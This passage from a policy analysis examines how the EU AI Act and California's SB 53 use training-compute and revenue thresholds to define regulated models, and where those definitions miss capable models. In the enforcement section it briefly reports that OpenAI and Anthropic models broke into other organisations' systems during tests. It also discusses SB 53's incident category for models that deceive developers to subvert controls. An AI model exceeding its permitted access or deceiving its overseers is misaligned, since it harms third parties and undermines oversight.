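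SB 53 and the upper tier of the EU Act combine the two forms accordingly. A number largely determines which companies have duties, but the duties are broad. The EU requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and California requires a safety framework whose content the developer mostly chooses. Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators or third parties must closely watch how companies fulfil such broad duties, because developers' incentives differ from the public interest. California provides less of this oversight than the EU, as SB 53 does not require outside audits and gives the state no power like the Commission's to evaluate a model itself.

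### The tests in SB 53

Section 22757.14 of SB 53, in AGORA's copy of the law, lists criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the law's definitions. Three concern how usable a definition is: whether a person can tell before starting to train or deploy a model that the law will apply, how complex it is to find out, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. The main numerical thresholds meet these criteria to different degrees.

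| Line | Can a developer tell in advance? | Is it simple? | Can others verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU) | Yes above the line, not fully below it | One number, with long rules on what counts | The Commission can; the public usually cannot |
| 10^26 operations (California, New York, Illinois) | Usually, unless later training takes the total over the line | One number, with a shorter and vaguer rule on what counts | Only with the developer's figures or a rough estimate |
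| $500 million in revenue (the same states) | Yes for the current year, but the answer may change in January | Yes, once the company has identified its affiliates | Yes if the company publishes its accounts |

A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold knows that the presumption applies, but a model below it may still belong to the upper tier because of its capabilities or a Commission decision. The American definitions have neither of these routes, so a developer that stays below 10^26 can be sure that its model is not a frontier model.

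That developer still has to predict its total. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the long initial run, because they found that later training usually added about 1 percent and rarely more than 14 percent, and because remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be a nuisance. The EU and the three states count later training anyway, so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the initial run may not know whether its model will count as a frontier model until it decides how much reinforcement learning to do.

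The revenue test is easier to predict over short periods because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Suppose a company earned $400 million in 2025 and starts training a frontier model in October 2026. If its 2026 revenue reaches $700 million, it becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027, partway through the project. The company can predict this change from its sales figures, but it could not predict its status in the same way under a definition based on capability.

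Publicly traded companies must publish audited accounts, so outsiders can check their revenue. Private companies in the United States generally do not have to publish theirs. But an error matters only when a company's revenue is close to $500 million, and an accountant or tax official could settle the question with ordinary records.

### Undisclosed training compute

Compute does worst on the third test. SB 53 requires a developer to produce a report when it releases a frontier model, but the report does not have to state the training compute, even though that determines whether the model counts as a frontier model. The law also does not require cloud companies to report large training runs, which would have put Heim and Koessler's suggestion into practice.

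Few companies volunteer how much compute they use in training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores leading developers' disclosures each year, found them most secretive about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to the new indicators and companies added to the index that year, but Stanford University (2025) called the whole industry "systemically opaque" about training compute and noted that many of the gaps had persisted for three years.

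According to the index's scoring guidance, reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a developer need only give the total compute for all stages of training to one significant figure to earn the point for compute. That is too imprecise for a model near a threshold. A reported figure of 1 × 10^26 could be rounded from anything between 9.5 × 10^25 and just under 1.5 × 10^26, so a reader could not tell which side of the American threshold the model was on. The Commission asks for two significant figures, but providers give them to the Commission, not the public.

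The companies that matter most to these laws are also the most secretive. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined the records of 62 selected AI systems. The records had a figure or estimate for the training compute of all 35 systems whose parameters anyone can download, but had none for 19 of the 27 closed systems, which people can use only through their developers' services.

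Epoch AI tries to fill such gaps with estimates. Its list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, but it rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision. None of those nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which account for 19 of the 33 models. For eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, Epoch AI gives no number and infers from their quality and their developers' resources that they probably passed the threshold.

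If a developer publishes neither a language model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, well above it. The method is also circular, because it infers compute from capability when the statutes use compute as a sign of capability. It will tend to overestimate compute for models that are unusually capable for the amount they used, and nobody outside the company will notice the error.

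It can also be uncertain whether a model exceeds the American threshold, which SB 53 sets at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but it considered anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible.

A regulator with access to a company's records could check whether it meets the numbers in these definitions. Journalists, researchers and competitors are much less able to notice that a company has failed to comply. The EU partly makes up for this with its duty to notify. California depends on the developer's own reading of the law, on whistleblowers, or on estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two.

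### How many models and developers?

The estimates for individual models are uncertain, but the totals show how few models the upper categories cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations, the level at which the Commission starts to presume that a model is general-purpose. Epoch AI's list for 10^25 has a tenth as many, from 12 developers. Only two models on that list, Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, have estimates above 10^26, and Grok-3's is 4.6 × 10^26. Grok-3 was therefore the only model on the list that outsiders could place in California's new category with much confidence when the state passed SB 53 in September 2025.

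Both counts are now more than a year old, and forecasters expected rapid growth. Epoch AI's central projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment and competition. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for training and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in earlier years.

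| Threshold | Category | Models by mid-2025, per Epoch AI | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | General-purpose model (EU presumption) | At least 324 | None given |
| 10^25 | Systemic risk (EU presumption) | 33, and 22 more that it could not rule out | 165 by the end of 2028, per Kumar and Manning (range 103 to 306) |
| 10^26 | Frontier model (California, New York, Illinois) | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028, per Kumar and Manning (range 45 to 148) |

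These figures only approximate the number of legally covered models. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU would not regulate a model offered only in China, for example, which makes their forecast too high. Companies that modify others' models may become providers themselves, which would make it too low. Epoch AI counts a model and its later versions as one if they share an initial training run. Its totals also include narrow models, which the lower EU tier and the American definitions exclude.

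The forecasts suggest the laws will not stay so narrow for long. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. By their median estimate, it would include 14 to 16 new models a year to 2028. A fixed threshold gives developers more certainty, since they may not know the size of the largest run if a rival did it, but under it a regulator that plans for a handful of models will eventually have to supervise dozens.

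### Did the numbers help the bills to pass?

Sponsors wanted to spare small companies. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature says that it aims to address the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A numerical threshold can make that promise believable. A start-up founder can quickly check that the company's revenue is below $500 million, but if a bill said only "large" developers, the founder would have to trust whoever interprets the word.

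It is harder to show that the threshold won votes. The best evidence comes from the European negotiations, where governments agreed to binding rules once the heavier duties applied only to a small upper tier of models. But the same compromise kept the codes of practice that France, Germany and Italy had asked for, so the agreement can't be attributed to the threshold alone.

In the United States, the same sort of exemption appeared in some bills that became law and some that did not. SB 1047 had a cost test and Utah's HB 286 had both of SB 53's numerical thresholds, yet neither became law. Anthropic defended SB 53's revenue threshold, but the main trade groups objected to it, and the bill's lighter duties are a simpler explanation for its success. At most, numerical exemptions removed one common objection.

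### What enforcement has done with the categories

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine providers for refusing a request for information.

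The AI Office sent its first requests within the month, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in dealings with the office, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, wrote about enforcement of the Act on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Her post may explain the later date.

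The requests followed the Act's tiers. Mondaq describes one set, about copyright and training data, sent to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office. The copyright and training-data duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. Another set, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, which apply only to the upper tier.

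The categories gave officials a basis for deciding whom to ask about what. Providers largely classified their own models, since the office expected them to have checked whether those models met the criteria for each tier. None of these accounts mentions a provider that disputed its category. The Commission has not named the recipients, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted, and it does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. A dispute over the 10^25 presumption could therefore be under way without the public knowing.

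The requests are also only a first step. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies in October, some of them Chinese, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so the Commission cannot yet enforce the duties for most models on Epoch AI's list. The Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Those facilities would let it replace a presumption based on compute with direct evidence of what a model can do.

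California's experience is harder to observe. SB 53's duties have applied since January 2026, and anyone can read the frameworks and release reports that developers post on their websites, apart from passages they redact to protect trade secrets or security. But reports of safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish its first summary of them from 1 January 2027, but the summary will be anonymized, so the public will not learn which developers have reported an incident.

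The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a precise definition of the model may settle little once something goes wrong. OpenAI notified the EU of the incident under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. California requires developers to report only four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from what the statute defines as a catastrophic risk. Nothing suggests that the break-in caused any of these harms.

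The fourth kind of incident covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so it would have to decide whether they had deceived it, whether the test was designed to provoke that, and how much the episode showed about catastrophic risk. A count of operations could establish that SB 53 covered the models, but OpenAI would still have to apply a standard to decide whether it had to report the incident.

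## Which models does a training-compute definition miss?

A compute threshold can miss a model that is as capable as those the legislators had in mind if its developer needed less computation to train it. Nobody then has to test the model or report on it. The threshold can also cover a model that has become unremarkable since the legislators chose the number, which creates paperwork for developers and takes up a regulator's time.

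In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that fixed thresholds would probably fail because the relationship between compute and performance was changing too quickly. At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, draws on her essay. Much of the evidence for and against her argument has appeared since.

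A model trained with less compute than the threshold can match the performance of one above it. Its developer may have used better training methods or transferred capability from a larger model. The model may also do more computation when people use it, or specialise in one narrow task.

### Better training methods

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It improves when researchers find better architectures (the arrangement of a model's parameters), training procedures or ways to choose data. Later developers need fewer operations for the same result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement at about threefold a year, citing an earlier study of language models. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

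Suppose a worrying capability, such as planning a complex cyberattack, first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. That is twice the American threshold and 20 times the European one. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs

2 × 10^26 ÷ *g*^*t* operations

to reach the same capability.

| Years after the first model | Compute needed at threefold yearly gains | Compute needed at sixfold yearly gains |
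|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^23 |

If the training compute needed for this capability falls to a third each year, it drops below the American threshold of 10^26 operations after about eight months and below the European threshold of 10^25 during the third year. A model with this capability trained after two years would still fall under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but it would not be a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois.

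The sixfold rate comes from a later Epoch AI paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, which made it possible to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. Its estimates of efficiency gains were higher than those of earlier studies, though broadly consistent with them. The central estimate is about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the capability would fall below the American threshold in less than five months and below the European one in 20 months.

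That estimate is very uncertain, which greatly affects how long the thresholds would cover the capability. If the true rate were twofold a year, the compute needed for the capability would fall below the American threshold in one year and below the European one in more than four. If it were tenfold, those times would be less than four months and about 16 months.

Efficiency may not even improve at the same yearly rate for every developer. The earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with and without particular innovations. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that untested ones added less than another factor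 of ten.

Most of the remaining gain that they could explain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was replacing the LSTM, an older architecture, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The other change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

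Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way, since their largest models had under 30 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. They also cite an argument that the 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high, which would lower the yearly rate to about twofold. If they are right that gains from new methods grow with scale, the steady decline in the table is too simple, and small developers benefit less than large ones. But the legal thresholds apply to very large training runs, where the gains would be greatest.

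### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as its new leading model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that trend, its initial training would have taken about 10^27 operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

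The explanation is post-training, the stages that follow the long initial run. Until recently, most language models took about 100 times more compute in the initial run than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed ways of training "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut the compute for the initial run about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on the initial run and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on the initial run and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because the data are limited and the figure varies between benchmarks.

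Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time to prepare, and its competitors were gaining on it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI had commercial reasons, unrelated to legal thresholds, to train a better model with less compute.

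It is unclear whether either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 but inferred this from benchmark scores, so the figure is rough. Epoch later suggested that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million, which would point to more compute. If the lower estimate is correct, GPT-5 was not a frontier model under SB 53 when California's legislature passed the law a month after the model's release, even though it was the best model available.

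Other models show a similar mismatch. The table combines capability scores from Ho and colleagues with training-compute estimates from Epoch AI. GPT-5 scores about one unit higher than GPT-4 on the capability scale.

| Model and setting | Capability score | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 2.65 | Very likely less than GPT-4.5 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 2.47 | Probably below 10^25 |
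| Claude Opus 4, with extended thinking | 2.26 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 6.4 × 10^25, low precision |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 3.8 × 10^25, low precision |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.60 | 2.1 × 10^25, low precision |

OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, probably took less training compute than even the EU's threshold. Yet it scored higher than Claude Opus 4, one of only two models on Epoch AI's list with a compute estimate above the American threshold. The ranking is inexact because a single score combines different kinds of skill. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted. Some of the compute estimates are also derived from benchmark scores. But the estimates for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 differ by a factor of at least 15, so moderate errors would not change which model used more compute.

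Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, defended thresholds on the grounds that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". This later became less true. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold each year. Three times the estimate for GPT-4 is 6.3 × 10^25, so by these figures most of those models fell below the American threshold.

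The mismatch may shrink again. Post-training had been growing so quickly that Epoch AI expected it to make up a large part of total training compute within about a year. Developers would then need more total compute to keep improving their models, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Distillation and the lag of open models

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a large "teacher", can take very little compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers who produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art models. It adds that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself produce a model more advanced than any before it.

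This dependence limits the problem for a compute definition. If the teacher is above the threshold, its developer has already had to assess the kinds of capability the student may acquire. But that assessment does not cover the student, which may have fewer safeguards and a different developer. New York's legislature addressed this with the distillation clause but later deleted it.

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives an example from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 86 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, scored 85.7 percent. According to the paper, Qwen3-235B took nearly 60,000 times as much compute to train.

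The 60,000-fold difference is misleading. Qwen3-235B has only about 29 times as many parameters as the distilled model, so by the usual formula it would have needed some 2,000 times as many training tokens to produce that gap. The figure makes more sense if it counts only the distillation step for the small model and leaves out the initial training of the 8-billion-parameter model DeepSeek built it on. California's definition would include at least the computation that the developer itself spent on the initial run, so the legally relevant gap is much smaller. The competition also has only 30 problems a year, all in mathematics, so equal scores on it are weak evidence that the two models are equally capable at other tasks.

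Distillation and better training methods both help open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to catch up with the leaders. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI concluded that capabilities at the frontier are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Its finding concerned open models small enough to run on a personal computer. A model with 30 billion parameters, which a well-equipped home computer can run in compressed form, reaches only 2.7 × 10^24 operations after training on 15 trillion tokens:

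6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

A model that people can run at home would pass the American threshold only if its developer trained it on more than 550 trillion tokens. It is therefore very unlikely to meet the statutory definition of a frontier model, even if it matches the previous year's leading model.

Benchmarks may exaggerate how quickly open models catch up, since a small model can learn to do well on popular tests without gaining the broader knowledge of a large one. Even if the true lag is somewhat longer than a year, officials will have limited time to prepare before similar capabilities spread to models that a law covering only the largest training runs would miss.

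### Computation at the time of use

A trained model does further computation, called inference, each time someone uses it. More inference can improve its results without adding to its training compute. The model can reason at greater length before answering, or make many attempts and choose the best. For example, suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 30 tries is

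1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96.

Making 30 attempts at a task helps most when the answer is easy to check, such as whether a piece of software works, and much less when neither the model nor its user can recognise the right answer.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the initial training run, including better prompting, fine-tuning and extra inference, can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would perform about as well as an unimproved model trained with 10^26. But they doubt that such improvements would let a model skip several generations, partly because some work better on larger models.

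*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is more pessimistic about thresholds, but it also describes limits to what extra inference can achieve. A GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because performance eventually stops improving until researchers find a new method. However, the paper includes results from the ARC Prize benchmark in which performance kept rising as inference compute increased 10,000-fold.

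Adding inference to a legal definition would be difficult. Training compute is a property of the model, whereas inference depends on what someone asks it to do. The same model may answer one person in a second and work for another for days, so a threshold that included inference could classify it differently for each person. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none attached an obligation to inference. The paper still considered training compute useful for identifying models that warrant closer scrutiny.

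### Small, specialised models

Some biological models could be dangerous with far less training compute than a chatbot needs, because they learn one kind of task from one kind of data. AlphaFold 2, for instance, predicts protein shapes. According to Heim and Koessler, such tools generally take about one-hundredth as much compute to train as general-purpose models. Epoch AI searched for biological models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none.

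The state laws did not copy the lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 had set for biological models. They also require a frontier model to be designed for generality, so they would exclude a highly specialised biological model however much training compute it used. Newsom had warned about small, specialised models of this sort in his veto message.

Hooker noted that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded the order's lower reporting threshold about sixfold but did not clearly pose more risk than earlier models. It used roughly 6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/150 of the general threshold.

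Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds suit biological tools. Few studies have tested whether these tools become predictably more capable as compute increases, and data quality matters much more for them than for general-purpose models. A low threshold would also cover many developers. Narrow models may therefore need a different kind of rule, as Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023. Leaving them out of a definition of "frontier model" is reasonable if another law covers them, but the definition does not ensure that such a law exists.

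### When ordinary models pass the threshold

Growing training budgets cause the opposite error, where the definition covers too many models. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the training compute of leading models has grown by four to five times a year. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold in about a year and a half. A threshold set near the size of the largest runs is soon well below them, and developers far behind the leaders begin to pass it.

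This is why Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models above a fixed threshold to increase every year. They estimate that the largest model in 2023 took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, so any model above 10^25 used at least a fifth as much compute as the largest. Once the largest training run reaches 10^27, a model trained with a hundredth of that compute will also meet the EU's threshold.

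The EU's upper tier starts at a compute level low enough to include models that are no longer advanced. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. On Ho and colleagues' scale, its original version scores 1.60, slightly below GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, and more than one unit below GPT-5. A model like GPT-4 would still exceed the 10^25 threshold and be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, although the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

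Some models need extra compute for reasons other than greater capability. In a model trained in many languages, the languages share its capacity, and the model may do worse in each of them than a model of the same size trained in only one. Hooker warns that a single threshold could therefore penalise developers who try to serve more languages.

Whether a fixed threshold covers too many models depends on whether the law is meant to identify the most advanced models or those above a certain level of danger. Most models above the threshold will eventually be well behind the most advanced ones. But because training methods improve, a new model trained with 10^26 operations will usually be more capable than one trained with the same amount several years earlier. If the concern is danger, the threshold therefore covers too many models only if models at that level turn out to be harmless or society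 has learned to cope with what they can do.

### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

Hooker objected to compute as a measure of risk, not only to fixed thresholds. She found no published justification for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Justifying a threshold would require officials to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which amounts of compute, which she argued researchers cannot do reliably. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but its practical abilities often improve irregularly. Researchers have predicted coding ability fairly well over a wide range of compute, but other abilities have been much more erratic. Many scaling studies also rely on fewer than 100 models.

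To support her claim that performance no longer depends mainly on size, she gave examples of small models beating large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than 22 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with no more than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent over two years.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than about model size. Falcon 180B took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, and Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23. The difference is only about fivefold because Meta trained its small model on far more data. Llama 3 8B still did better with less compute, which supports Hooker's point, though less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

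Gupta and colleagues argued that regulators pay too much attention to models and too little to data. In their view, risk arises when someone combines a model with particular data for a particular purpose, whether the data comes from training or from documents that a user supplies later. Training compute does not capture this. The formula of six operations per parameter per token gives the same result for a trillion tokens of celebrity news as for a trillion tokens of virology papers.

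Much of the evidence from Gupta and colleagues comes from small image models. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in pictures, against 73.4 for Google's PaliGemma, which has 3 billion. This shows that a specialised model can beat a larger general one at a single task, but both models are far below any legal threshold. They also report that image classifiers became more accurate within a year while their computation fell from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations. Those totals are far too small for a training run and appear to count the work of processing one image, so they are weak evidence about training compute.

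Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that she had raised relevant problems but overlooked what thresholds are for. A first filter only has to select models for testing, so it does not have to measure risk itself. They compared it with American environmental regulation, in which officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and investigate thoroughly only if it does.

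The reply deals well with objections about models above the threshold. Hooker pointed out that two models may have the same training compute although only one has had safety training. If the threshold is only a first filter, the tests that follow can reveal this difference. They can also show that a very large model is harmless, and having covered it imposes little burden if the initial duties are light. Hooker was also concerned that smaller models, too, produce offensive text or leak private data. Heim and Koessler can answer that they would leave such harms to rules that apply regardless of compute.

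The reply is much weaker for models below the threshold, because testing can correct a filter that lets too many models through, but nobody tests the models it excludes. In the environmental comparison, officials who want to avoid missing dangerous sites have to set the first level low and accept some unnecessary investigations. The American threshold of 10^26 was set high instead. Heim and Koessler described it as above the frontier of 2024 and acknowledged that a threshold there might miss risky models. They assumed that models below it would be very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, but the scores of o4-mini and GPT-5 make that harder to assume.

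They suggested that regulators should revise thresholds as training methods improve, but recognized why this would be difficult. To keep covering the same level of capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold about as fast as efficiency improves. Each reduction would cover more companies, many of them with little money, and increase the cost of supervision. Raising the threshold would spare those companies but leave out more capable models. Heim and Koessler add that the right threshold also depends on how well society can defend itself, so efficiency gains do not always require a lower one.

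The EU can cover some of the missed models without changing its compute threshold, because a model like o4-mini could still enter the upper tier through its capabilities or a Commission decision. California, New York and Illinois have no such alternative.

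## Would capability or company size define these models better?

The American definitions exclude a model like o4-mini, however capable it is. Legislators could correct this by defining the category by what a model can do, or by defining which companies they want to regulate and applying the law to everything those companies build. Either change would require them to settle questions that a compute threshold lets them avoid.

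### What a capability definition has to specify

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes different uses for compute, capability and risk. Compute would be the first filter, as Heim and Koessler also argue. Capability is a better proxy for danger, so it should determine when a company must add safeguards before a step such as releasing a model. An estimate of the risk itself would be the ideal basis for that decision, and other industries use such estimates. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model nearly as reliably, so the paper recommends using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds.

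In that scheme, a capability threshold applies to a model that someone is already examining. A legal definition based on capability would also have to determine who must examine their models at all, as a compute threshold does.

Legislators can describe capabilities in general terms and leave others to judge which models have them, or they can name tests and scores. Executive Order 14110 took the general approach. As quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, it covered models that perform well at dangerous tasks, such as by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts who want to make biological weapons. The order covered these models even if their developers had added safeguards, but it gave no figure for "substantially". The institute notes that nobody can establish such performance with the certainty of a compute total.

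A third approach compares the model with others. In May 2024, SB 1047's performance clause compared models with one trained using more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The date fixed the standard, so more models would have met it each year. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises as those improve. Legislators who write a comparison therefore have to choose between the two meanings that "frontier" had in 2023, a level of danger and a leading edge.

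### European attempts to measure capability

According to the European Commission, its science service, the Joint Research Centre, published six outside studies on classifying general-purpose models in 2025. The studies offer advice and do not state the Commission's position. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) tried to express the Act's "high-impact capabilities" as a number.

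They collected the scores of 33 models on four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 69 percent of the variation, and they interpreted it as general capability. With each benchmark score written as a fraction of 1, the formula is

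capability = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

A regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an illustration. For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is

2.60 × 0.732 + 3.27 × 0.359 + 2.30 × 0.452 + 1.98 × 0.829 − 5.25 ≈ 0.51,

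or 0.52 with unrounded weights. Llama 3.1 405B would therefore have stayed out of the upper tier on capability, although its training compute was nearly four times the EU threshold. Other models show the opposite mismatch. The table adds the compute figures given in earlier sections to scores from the trial. It shows cases where the measures disagree, with GPT-4o for reference, and is not a representative sample.

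| Model | Capability score | Training compute | As capable as GPT-4o? | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25, low precision | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

The number of models that qualify depends heavily on the reference model. Nine of the 33 models scored at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two scored at least as high as OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference by July 2025. Their method can rank models, but officials would still have to decide how high a model must rank to count as "most advanced".

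A high score also does not show that a model can do anything dangerous. The EU's code of practice, which guides providers once a model is in the upper tier, calls for more specific evidence. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes the code's list of capabilities and propensities that providers must evaluate.

### How a test can give the wrong answer

DeepSeek-R1 finished third from last in the trial, although DeepSeek built it on DeepSeek-V3, which came fifth. R1 reasons at length and kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledged the fault and presented the trial only as a demonstration. Officials would probably notice such an absurd result for a famous model, but they could easily miss a smaller error in a model near the threshold. The data contain at least one other odd result, in which Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, has a slightly higher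 mathematics score than o1-preview. This may be one of the few missing values that the team estimated statistically.

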